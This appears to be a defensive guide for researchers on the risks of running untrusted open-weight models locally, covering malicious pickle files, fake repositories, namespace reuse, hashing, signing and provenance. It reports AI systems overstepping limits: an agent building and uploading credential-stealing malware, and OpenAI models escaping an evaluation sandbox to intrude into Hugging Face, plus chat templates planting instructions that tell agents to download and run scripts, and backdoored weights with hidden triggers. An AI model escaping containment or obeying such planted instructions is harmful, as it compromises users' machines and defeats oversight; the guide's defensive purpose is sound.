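# Safe practices for researchers running untrusted model weights locally

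## What a downloaded model contains and how it can do harm

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Researchers download such models to study them, to adapt them, or to work on data they are not allowed to send to a commercial service. Most get them from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, has more than three million public repositories, each containing one published model's weights, configuration, code and documentation.

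Weights are untrusted when the person running them cannot vouch for their origin and history. Most such weights are probably harmless, but harmful ones have much the same kind of page on the hub. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of attacker: a developer who uploads a harmful model on purpose, and an intruder who takes over a reputable author's account and publishes under that name. Someone can also alter the files on their way to the user, at a mirror site or in the local cache of earlier downloads. Some authors also publish insecure code out of carelessness. A well-known name on the page is therefore not enough reason to trust the files.

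### The parts of a repository

A typical repository for a language model holds six kinds of material, and a different program reads each of them.

| Part | Usual form | What it does | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or more large files | Hold the learned numbers | The loading library, or a runtime such as llama.cpp |
| Configuration | `config.json` | Gives the type and size of the network; can also name Python files to import | The loading library, before it reads the weights |
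| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` and similar files | Splits text into numbered pieces (tokens) and joins them again | The tokenizer library, for every message and reply |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or an entry in another file | Turns a conversation into the text the model reads | A template engine, before every reply |
| Python code (optional) | Files such as `modeling_*.py` | Defines a network that the library does not already know | The Python interpreter, if the user permits it |
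| Instructions | The model card (the repository's front page) and setup scripts | Explain how to install and run the model | The user, and then whatever program the user starts |

Model weights come in a checkpoint, which is one or more saved files. The serialization format defines how programs write the model to a file and read it back. Pickle, Python's general format for saved objects, can call functions while a program is reading the file. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative that stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. GGUF followed in August 2023 and puts weights, settings and chat template into a single file, which suits people who run language models on their own computers. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li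 and colleagues, 2025).

A standard network needs no code of its own, because the loading library already contains the code and the configuration file only supplies the sizes. But a group that invents a new way of encoding word order, for example, must also publish the Python that applies the weights, or every user would have to rewrite it. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Nearly two thirds of those models generate text, including DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model. A researcher who refuses all custom code will sometimes have to give up a legitimate model.

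### From download to first reply

Suppose a researcher wants to try a text model from Hugging Face using Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. The researcher encounters untrusted material before downloading anything, by reading the model card and perhaps copying a command from it. If the card includes instructions to run a setup script, that script is an ordinary program that runs with all the permissions of the user who starts it.

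Researchers usually load a model with a single line of Python that calls `from_pretrained`. The call downloads several files to a local cache, which later loads reuse. The library then reads the configuration to determine what kind of network to build. If the configuration points to Python files in the repository, the library imports them only when the user has set the `trust_remote_code` option. Siddiq and colleagues explain that this code runs with the same privileges as any other Python process on the machine. It can read the user's files and open network connections, even before the library loads the weights.

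Next the library reads the weights. With safetensors it copies numbers into memory, whereas an unrestricted pickle loader follows instructions written by the file's author. In either case, a complicated program is parsing data from a stranger, who may be able to exploit a bug in the program.

When the researcher types a first message, the template engine wraps it in the text that the chat template prescribes, the tokenizer converts the result to numbers, and the model computes a reply. The template also came from the repository, so the template's author can add sentences to the prompt that never appear in the chat window. The reply is untrusted data too. A person may paste a command from it into a terminal, and an agent (a model connected to tools it can operate) may run the command without anyone checking it first.

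### Five threats

The points of entry along this route give rise to five threats.

1. A fake repository whose instructions or scripts install malware. The weights may be genuine, or there may be none.
2. A file that runs code when a program loads it, because the format or the library permits this.
3. A file that exploits a flaw in the loader, so that code runs where the loader's designers meant to prevent it.
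4. Altered weights, or an altered chat template, that change the model's behaviour.
5. Harmful actions through tools, once the model can operate a command line, a browser or an email account.

Threat 1 takes the least skill, and it has reached large numbers of people. In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a genuine OpenAI release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it copied the original model card almost word for word and added a script that installed an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and similar secrets, on Windows machines. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours, with more than 240,000 downloads and 667 likes, most of the likes from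 automated accounts. Not every download led to an infection, since the user still had to run the script. In October, Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026) reported that fake copies of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model, mined cryptocurrency for their publishers, and that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

Threat 2 comes mainly through pickle files and custom code. On November 24, 2026, an account published a supposed version of the Llama model whose configuration directed the library to Python files that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog traced the upload to an AI agent, which had published its own keys by testing the code on its own machine. Hugging Face gave no warning about the account's second model, which had no weights.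 It disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. Some files don't run their malicious code until the model computes its first output, so loading a file without incident is weak evidence that it is clean.

A user can avoid threat 2 by refusing the format or withholding permission. Threat 3 comes from a flaw in the loader itself, which stays open until the developers find and fix it and the user installs the update. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines Keras and Skops, two Python libraries with loading methods presented as secure, and reports six previously unknown ways to make them run an attacker's code during loading. Both libraries describe a model in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, instead of pickle, but they treated parts of the JSON text as names of functions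 to call. All six flaws received CVE numbers, the public identifiers of known software vulnerabilities.

Threat 4 needs no malicious code on the machine. An attacker can train a model a little further so that it works normally until a hidden trigger in the input switches it to planted behaviour. Experimenters have done this many times. Changing the chat template is even easier, because it takes a text editor and no training, and attackers have done it outside the laboratory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of 3.27 million repositories that found five malicious models. Some had templates that made the model print a command for the user to run.

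Others among the five models show how threat 4 leads to threat 5. Their templates inserted a false instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The weights themselves can have the same effect if training has made the model inclined to misuse its tools. A July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face showed how far a capable agent can get. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion from end to end and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models, including an internal prototype, took part. These were not weights downloaded from a stranger, and Hugging Face found no evidence that public models had been tampered with. Still, an agent on a researcher's machine may find easier targets than a hub's production servers.

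### From demonstrations to theft

Programmers have known since at least 2011 that loading a pickle file from an untrusted source is dangerous. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* warns of this and leaves the final check to the user. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in early 2024, reports that a scan of new uploads to Hugging Face found about 100 models with harmful payloads. Most were in the format of PyTorch, the most widely used library for building such models.

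JFrog judged that most of these payloads came from researchers or bug hunters who wanted to prove that code would run, for instance by opening the calculator. It told Ars Technica that 10 were "truly malicious" (*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*). JFrog was most worried by a PyTorch model from a new user. When loaded, the model opened a reverse shell, a connection through which someone elsewhere can type commands on the victim's machine. Even this case was ambiguous, because the address at the other end belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near copy that appeared later carried a note telling people not to download it. JFrog let the code connect from an isolated decoy machine full of fake secrets, but the connection closed after a day without anyone sending a command.

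Later cases are harder to explain as innocent. Kellas and colleagues note that by 2025 researchers had found pickle models whose payloads stole credentials. No one has suggested a research purpose for the infostealer and the cryptocurrency miners of 2026.

Estimates of how common the problem is depend on what is counted. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures from Protect AI, a company that checks Hugging Face with a scanner that inspects model files without loading them. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Digregorio and colleagues also cite a study that monitored the hub for three months and found 91 malicious models. The first count is much larger because a scanner flags anything that could be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues manually examined the operations in one popular language model that Hugging Face's scanner had marked as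 suspicious and found it benign. The chance that a given download is an attack is therefore small, though nobody can estimate it well, and attackers are trying to raise it by imitating popular releases.

### What is at stake

Credentials are the first concern because they are easy to steal and give access to other systems. A research machine often holds access tokens for model hubs and cloud computing, keys for remote servers, and passwords saved in a browser. After the May 2026 case, heise online advised anyone who had run the script to treat the whole system as infected and those passwords as potentially compromised. If a stolen hub token permits uploads, the thief can also publish another harmful model under the researcher's name.

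Data on the machine is exposed in the same way, including unpublished results and records about study participants. The wider network is also at risk. JFrog warned that an attacker with a shell on one computer could reach an organisation's internal systems, and a university machine with access to shared storage or a computing cluster is a useful entry point for such an attack.

An altered model can also make research invalid, and this harm is easier to overlook because nothing goes missing. When a team measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests, the result depends on both the weights and the chat template. If somebody has altered either, the team's paper will report the altered version's behavior under the original model's name. The error can then spread as others build on the files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that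 Protect AI had flagged and found that open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%. It also counted 419 models that had been fine-tuned from flagged ones, and found no check of where a model came from in the recurring patterns of code around the flagged models.

### What running a model locally does and does not protect

People often choose local models for security, with some reason. Prompts and documents stay on the user's own hardware, and no provider can log them, change the model without warning or refuse a request. According to SecurityBrief UK, commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands after the July 2026 breach, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. This kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving the company's environment during the analysis.

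But the five threats come with the files, and running a model locally exposes the researcher's machine to them. When a researcher uses a hosted model, the provider's servers load the checkpoint and the researcher receives only text, so a malicious file would harm the provider. On a local machine, the same file opens next to the researcher's own keys and data, with no provider's security team in between. The gain in privacy can also be lost, because code from the repository can send out the researcher's documents if it runs and can reach the internet.

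## Checking who published the model

A repository's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Two accounts can't have the same name at the same time, but account owners can call their models anything, so any number of strangers can publish a "Llama" or a "Qwen2". Most of the checking therefore concerns the account name.

The check has four steps and usually takes a few minutes.

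1. Find the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub.
2. Compare the account name in the address with the one the developer gives, character by character. An extra hyphen or a digit in place of a letter means a different account.
3. Open the account's page and look at how old it is, what else it has published, and when.
4. Write down the revision, which is the identifier of one exact version of the repository, and download that version.

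The link in step 1 has to run from the developer to the hub. A link from the hub to the developer isn't evidence of who published the model, because anyone can link to a famous company. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 had a working link to OpenAI's real documentation because the attacker had copied it along with the rest of the model card.

Sometimes the original developer doesn't link to the version a researcher wants. Volunteers convert many models to GGUF, and others publish "uncensored" versions, altered so that the model stops refusing requests. Safety researchers often want these uncensored versions, and attackers seem to know there is demand, since all five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were advertised as uncensored. A researcher using a converted or altered version needs to check whoever made it, because the original developer's reputation doesn't show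 that it is safe. A researcher who only needs a different file format can avoid the problem by downloading the original weights and converting them at home.

Step 3 is more useful for spotting a suspicious account than for confirming a trustworthy one. The account that published a credential-stealing "Llama" on November 24, 2026 was new, and ThreatRoundup reports that it came back under a different name five hours later. An account's uploads can also be suspicious, for instance if it posted half a dozen models from unrelated developers on one day. An old account with a sensible history is better, but an intruder may have taken it over, or an attacker may have created it and waited. Honest newcomers also have new accounts, so for a doctoral student's first model, a link from the paper or the university page can confirm the publisher when the account's history can't.

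### Why popularity is weak evidence

The fake OpenAI release would have failed at step 2, since the account was called Open-OSS. Many people probably never checked the account name because the repository was first on the hub's trending list. HiddenLayer concluded that somebody had almost certainly inflated both its download count, about 244,000, and its 667 likes. The evidence is clearer for the likes, because all but ten came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns. 504 accounts used a first name, a last name and some digits, and 153 used an adjective, a noun and some digits. The downloads are harder to judge from outside, but such counters register file requests, and one script can make thousands of them.

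The copied model card differed from the original only in telling users to clone the repository and run the added script. The script began by printing fake training output, and the function that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it checked file integrity. To a user who watched the screen or skimmed the code, the script would have looked roughly like a normal model loader. On Linux and macOS, the harmful step failed silently.

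HiddenLayer also found that some of the suspicious accounts followed a second publisher, which had uploaded six repositories on April 24, two weeks before the discovery. The repositories had names that borrowed from DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known models, and all six contained nearly the same script. Follower counts are therefore no more reliable than likes for judging a publisher. Hugging Face removed the OpenAI imitation after HiddenLayer reported it.

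The fake Qwen2 models reached fewer people but kept reappearing. Pluto Security traced 31 repositories to seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September 2026. According to Antipov, who summarises the company's investigation, the attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. Such servers are useful for mining cryptocurrency. The attack relied on users having set `trust_remote_code` and needed no software flaw.

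The most popular of these repositories, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by October 28, out of roughly 32,000 for the whole campaign. It was the fake without a neural network, so a user who tried to get a reply from it would have noticed, but the miner would already have been running. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had raised no alarm because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote, the main repository had been blocked, but a copy under another account was still online.

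Pluto Security warns that downloads do not equal infected servers, and its estimate that the attacker earned about $5,000 suggests a modest number of victims. The exact number hardly matters to a researcher choosing a model, because download counts do not separate malicious repositories from honest ones. Malicious repositories in 2026 had anywhere from a few hundred downloads to a quarter of a million, and honest ones cover the same range. A year of use in other groups' published work is better evidence, since it is much harder to fake than a sudden rise in downloads.

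Deleting a model from one hub also leaves any copies elsewhere in place. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from Düzgün's scan. On the same day Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the malicious files still available from Ollama, a popular program and library for running local models, where its page showed 173 downloads. The file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, exactly matched that of the malicious file. If a model has disappeared from Hugging Face, a researcher should find out why before downloading it elsewhere.

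### When a genuine name changes hands

Even a careful comparison of names can fail, because a publisher's name can pass to someone else. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name and create a repository under the old model's name. Every program and tutorial that still gives the old address then leads to the new owner's files. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in 2025 and called it model namespace reuse.

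If the original developer deleted the account, users have some warning, because the address stops working until somebody claims it. A transfer is riskier. Suppose one company buys another and moves the acquired company's models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one so existing code keeps working, and users may never learn that the models have moved. If the old account is later deleted, a stranger can register its name and upload a model at the old address. The stranger's model then takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

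Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models from Hugging Face whose authors had deleted their accounts, and Google's catalogue still marked them as verified. Unit 42 registered an abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to Unit 42's servers. Both services deployed it. The team reached a container with limited access on Vertex AI and obtained the permissions of the machine that served the model on Azure AI Foundry. Unit 42 removed the harmful code after these demonstrations. Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models without an author and blocks their deployment.

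Individual researchers have no such scan. Unit 42 searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names were free to claim. The references appeared in default settings and example notebooks as well as in the main code. A researcher reproducing a result from three years ago would ordinarily run the paper's code with whatever model address it contains. It is worth opening that address in a browser first. If the hub redirects to another account, the researcher should confirm the move with the developer and put the new address in the code. If the account is newer than the paper, that is a warning sign that someone else may have claimed the name.

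### What a pinned revision fixes

Hugging Face stores each model as a repository in Git, a system that records every change to a set of files. Each recorded state is called a commit, and its identifier is a long string of digits and letters that Git computes from the files and their history. By default, `from_pretrained` fetches the latest version, but a user can pin the download to one commit by passing its identifier in the `revision` setting. The full identifier is the one to record, because the repository's owner can move a label such as `main` or `v1.0` to different files at any time.

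Pinning a download to a specific commit protects against changes made after the check. If the owner turns malicious or an intruder takes over the account, the researcher's code still requests the old files. Pinning also reduces the risk from reused names. A stranger who claims an abandoned name starts with an empty repository that lacks the old commit, so the download fails with an error instead of fetching the wrong model. Pinning also lets colleagues who want to repeat an experiment get the same version. For sensitive work, Unit 42 also recommends keeping a scanned copy of the whole repository in storage that the user controls.

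One of the campaigns that Düzgün uncovered shows the limits most clearly. An account called Mir2k published models with a Windows trojan attached to the end of the file, in a part that programs running GGUF models never read. On November 26 the account updated the chat template so that the model began each reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that earlier downloads contained the trojan without the trigger. A researcher who had pinned an earlier revision would have avoided the bad template but would still have had the trojan on disk, and would have downloaded it again on every new machine that used the pin.

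Pinning a model to one revision preserves the files as they were when checked, including any problems the check missed. It also keeps out later fixes, so someone has to review from time to time what the developer has changed and why. Pinning doesn't freeze anything outside the repository. The script in the fake OpenAI release fetched its commands from a public web page, so the attacker could swap the malware without changing any files on Hugging Face. A configuration file can also point to Python code in a second repository, and that code has to be pinned separately.

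### Whether the hub itself can be trusted

These checks assume that the hub displays account names correctly and sends the files that belong to the requested revision. The intrusion of July 2026 gave reason to question that assumption. The software company Elastic says it lasted from about July 9 to July 13. The AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited the hub's dataset-processing software, and then moved through several internal clusters of machines, in about 17,600 separate actions.

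Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, an environment cut off from the open internet, but got out through a previously unknown flaw in other software OpenAI was running.

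No hosted model is reported to have been affected. Hugging Face said it had verified that its own published software packages and container images were clean, but for public models, datasets and applications it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The second statement is weaker, as might be expected with so many models on the hub, and Hugging Face made it within days of the intrusion, while still assessing whether customer data had been affected. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

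A researcher who pinned a model before July 9 can check whether its repository has changed since then and ask the developer about any commits from that week. This would reveal files that someone uploaded in the normal way with a stolen token. It might miss files that an intruder altered directly in storage. To detect those, the researcher needs hashes or signatures from a source other than the hub.

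Nvidia will probably soon own Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang, who leads the chip company, announced on September 3 that it had agreed to buy the hub for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so as of December 2026 Nvidia does not yet own the hub. Huang promises that it will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there, and after the sale it would also control the system that shows users who owns each account.

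## Checking the files with hashes, signatures and provenance records

A researcher who has downloaded a pinned revision from the right account still needs to know whether the files on disk are the ones the developer released. Three checks can help, listed here from weakest to strongest, though a harmful model can pass all of them. A matching hash proves that a file is identical to a reference copy. A valid signature proves that the holder of a key or account approved the file. A provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of how a model was made, proves that the signer made that statement, but the statement may be false.

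### Comparing hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a 40-gigabyte checkpoint produces a completely different string, and nobody is known to have made two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Computing the hash needs no special software, since Linux has the command `sha256sum` and Windows has `Get-FileHash`.

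How much a match proves depends on where the reference hash came from. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file. Comparing a download with that hash will catch a transfer error, or a file that someone altered on a mirror site or in the local cache. It won't catch a file that someone altered on Hugging Face itself, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. To catch that, the researcher needs a hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's website, the appendix of a paper, or a colleague's older copy. For models published before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the researcher can use the hash of a copy downloaded before July 9.

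Recording the hashes on the day of the download is useful even without an outside reference. They can't show that the first copy was good, but they will reveal any later change to it. They also identify the exact file if somebody later finds it malicious, which is how Cornelißen recognised the trojan on Ollama.

### The argument for signing models

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models need signatures because users currently have to trust the publisher and the hub completely. The publisher can write anything in the model card. Someone inside the hub could replace a model, and so could anyone with a stolen access token. In 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked tokens for Hugging Face, where some account holders can change hundreds of models. The altered files would still appear under the correct account name.

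The proposal aims to detect such attacks because preventing them has proved hard. It follows a precedent from the web. After intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites, engineers created public logs of all the certificates such companies issue. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model publishers to be able to do the same with signatures.

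They also present the opposing view that open models have more urgent problems, the tools are still changing too fast, and any good solution would add too much overhead. Their measurements largely answer the last objection. On a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, hashing and signing the 30 GB repository of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds, and the 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes. Hashing took almost all of the time for the larger model and was limited by disk read speed, so an ordinary workstation will be slower. Once the hashes are ready, verifying a signature takes about 6 milliseconds.

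Signatures would probably have done little to stop the best-known attacks of 2026, which used fake repositories under the attackers' own account names. An attacker can validly sign a fake, so a signature would have exposed the imitation OpenAI release only to users who checked that OpenAI had signed it. Those users would probably have noticed the wrong account name anyway. Signing is more useful against a stolen account or a compromised hub, where the wrong files appear under the right account name.

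### How signing and verification work

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models of any type and size. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the format with Google, Nvidia, the security company HiddenLayer and others. A publisher can sign with an ordinary long-lived key or with Sigstore, a service that many open-source software projects use. Signing with Sigstore has five steps.

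1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the release and writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this account to a newly created signing key and typically expires after about ten minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest with the key. The publisher never needs the key again, so there is nothing to store and little for a thief to steal.
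4. Sigstore adds the signing event to its transparency log, a public record to which it can add entries but from which it cannot remove them unnoticed. It sends back a proof that the entry exists.
5. The publisher uploads the signature file, usually called `model.sig`, next to the model. It contains the manifest, the signature, the certificate and the proof from the log.

One signature should cover the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that if a publisher signs only the weights, anyone who can edit the repository can change the chat template or configuration without invalidating the signature.

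The researcher first decides whose signature to accept, since the software cannot make that choice. The researcher then passes that identity to the command `model_signing verify`, together with the login service behind it, the model's folder and the signature file. According to Sigstore's guide to the program, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the command first checks that the signature is valid, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. It also checks the proof that the signing event is in the log.

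Researchers should get the signer's expected identity from the developer's own website. If they copy it from the model card, an attacker who controls the repository can supply both the signature and the name to check it against. The certificate proves only that the signer controlled a certain account. Anyone can open an email account with a company's name in it, so researchers should check the address character by character, as they should the account name on the hub.

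*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that users write down a policy for these decisions. The policy names the trusted signers and can include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files. A researcher's policy also needs a rule for unsigned models, since most models are unsigned. CoSAI advises checking the signature right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading, because someone may have changed the files in the meantime.

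### An example with one altered shard

Publishers usually split a large checkpoint into several files, called shards. Suppose a signed model has four shards, and an attacker with a stolen hub token replaces the third with a version with some weights changed. The new file has the same name and size, and the model loads normally.

A researcher downloads the model and runs the verifier. The signature is valid because the attacker hasn't changed the manifest it covers. The verifier then hashes the four shards. Only the third doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails. The failure doesn't prove an attack, since a damaged download would give the same result, but the researcher now knows which file to investigate.

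The attacker could try to avoid this failure in several ways.

| Attacker's next move | Signature | Hashes | Signer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Third shard differs | Expected | Fails |
| Put the new hash in the manifest | Invalid | Match | Expected | Fails |
| Sign a new manifest from another account | Valid | Match | Wrong | Fails, because the researcher named the signer |
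| Sign a new manifest from the developer's stolen account | Valid | Match | Expected | Passes |
| Delete the signature file | Missing | Nothing to compare | None | Depends on the researcher's policy |

The stolen account in the fourth row is the login used for signing. If this is separate from the hub account, the attacker would have to steal both. Signing would also leave an entry in the transparency log. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, and a developer who does so would find a signature that nobody on the team had made. But a researcher who downloads the model before the developer raises the alarm gets no warning.

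The last row describes what is easiest for an attacker to do and for a user to overlook. If a developer normally signs its models, researchers should treat a missing signature as a failed check. They should also check for added files. IBM, which signs models in its Granite family, tells users to make sure before verifying that nobody has added, removed or changed a file in their copy.

### Who signs and who checks

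Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using the OpenSSF format. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to do this at scale. IBM publishes the signer identity that users should require when verifying its Granite models. On Kaggle, Google's data science hub, Google and OpenSSF built a prototype that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the hub then verifies the signature and displays the result, and that users can repeat the check. This requires almost no effort from publishers. However, the hub confirms the uploader's identity, so an intruder with full control of the hub could perhaps obtain signatures in other people's names, though these would appear in the log.

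Hugging Face has an older system in which publishers sign their commits with personal GPG keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. The share may have changed since then, but most repositories probably still have no signature to check.

Few publishers on PyPI, Python's package index, signed their packages with personal keys, and users could not verify many of the signatures. PyPI's maintainers dropped support for these signatures in 2023. PyPI adopted attestations signed with Sigstore in November 2024, six months after the package manager Homebrew, and Sigstore reports that Maven Central, the main Java registry, followed in January 2025. Sigstore seems to have made signing practical for software by sparing publishers the work of managing keys, and it might do the same for models.

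Not everyone who could check signatures does. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that even for Nvidia's signed catalogue, verification at download is still a manual step. One tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on clusters of machines, automatically checks a model's signature before the program that uses it starts. The software company Red Hat includes the tool in one of its products. A laboratory with a shared cluster could use it to apply the same policy to all users.

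Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers behave when nothing forces them to check. They started with a January 2026 list of 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them in open-source code, mentioned 21,313 times across 5,040 projects. They then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects. After converting each file to a graph of how data moves through the program, they used an algorithm to search the graphs for structures that recurred around a flagged model's name.

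None of the 195 distinct patterns contained a hash comparison, a signature check or any other verification of the model's origin. Some of the code tested a condition before loading the model, but for other reasons, such as to see whether a copy was already in the cache.

Protect AI's scanner flags anything that could be dangerous, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The flagged model with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. The figure of 3,757 therefore doesn't measure how many attacks have reached open-source projects.

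The finding about missing checks is more reliable, because code that never verifies a harmless model's origin would also accept a harmful one. Still, the method finds only habits common enough to recur, the team left out test files, and a developer may have compared hashes by hand before writing any code. Developers also have less help checking models than checking ordinary software. Package managers can store the expected hash of every package in a project and reject a file that doesn't match, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent that ties a model's name to a verified hash.

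### When the signed model is itself harmful

The main objection to signing is that it protects a model only from the moment of signing. If somebody poisoned the training data, or an employee tampered with the training, the developer will sign the damaged model in good faith and every check will pass. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. A malicious developer can also sign a harmful model. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone gives no information about what a model does or how its developer produced it.

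CoSAI recommends signing models earlier and more often. If the training system signs the checkpoint as soon as training ends, and the release team signs again at publication, comparing the two will reveal any change made in between. Someone who fine-tunes a signed model can add their own signature and refer to the original one, so that users can trace the model's history to its source.

The signer can attest to more than the hashes. A provenance attestation has the form "identity A states that process P produced this model from inputs I". The inputs might include the training data, the base model and the version of the training code. A researcher can then reject any model whose attestation lists a dataset known to contain poisoned examples. A signer can also attest to a property of the model, such as its score on a safety benchmark.

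The signer may still be lying or mistaken. CoSAI reasons that signers cannot disown a signed statement, so users who discover a false one can stop trusting whoever signed it. This puts pressure on a company with a reputation to lose, but does little to deter somebody using an account they created last week and will abandon next week.

A mathematical proof that a model came from the stated data would be much stronger. Meiklejohn and colleagues reviewed methods for this in 2025 and found none that were practical for large models. They propose a more modest measure, in which the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the training data, a fixed value that reveals nothing about the contents. The developer could later prove whether a particular document was in the committed set without disclosing the rest. That would help if a poisoned document came to light, although users would still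 have to trust that the developer committed to the data it actually used.

A bill of materials for AI is a list of a model's components, such as its datasets, base model and software. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were originally developed for ordinary software. These lists are most useful after something has gone wrong, because an organisation can search them for every model that used a bad dataset. In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif objects that these formats describe a model's history without any cryptographic verification. An unsigned list is therefore about as trustworthy as a model card. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data to each output, but the draft is one person's work and not yet a standard.

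### Rebuilding a converted file

A developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Many local users run quantized copies, usually made by volunteers with no connection to the developer. A volunteer can sign the converted file, but the signature would be just as valid if the volunteer had altered the weights before signing.

Repeating the conversion and checking that it gives the same file would close this gap. Software distributors already do this. For example, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, can be rebuilt so that every byte matches. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether the same could be done for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded everything that Liu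 and Tsai's procedure required.

The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of the 198. However, only 19 model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the conversion program, that the publisher had used, and none gave the compiler, processor type or floating-point settings. These details affect the result because the program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each one. A tiny rounding difference can lead the search to a different scale, which changes the stored bytes.

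Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories, comparing only the weights, not the metadata. They reproduced one file by following the model cards alone. They added two missing settings: whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation, and which precision the publisher had chosen for each group of weights. With these settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor, and five did on an ARM processor. The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

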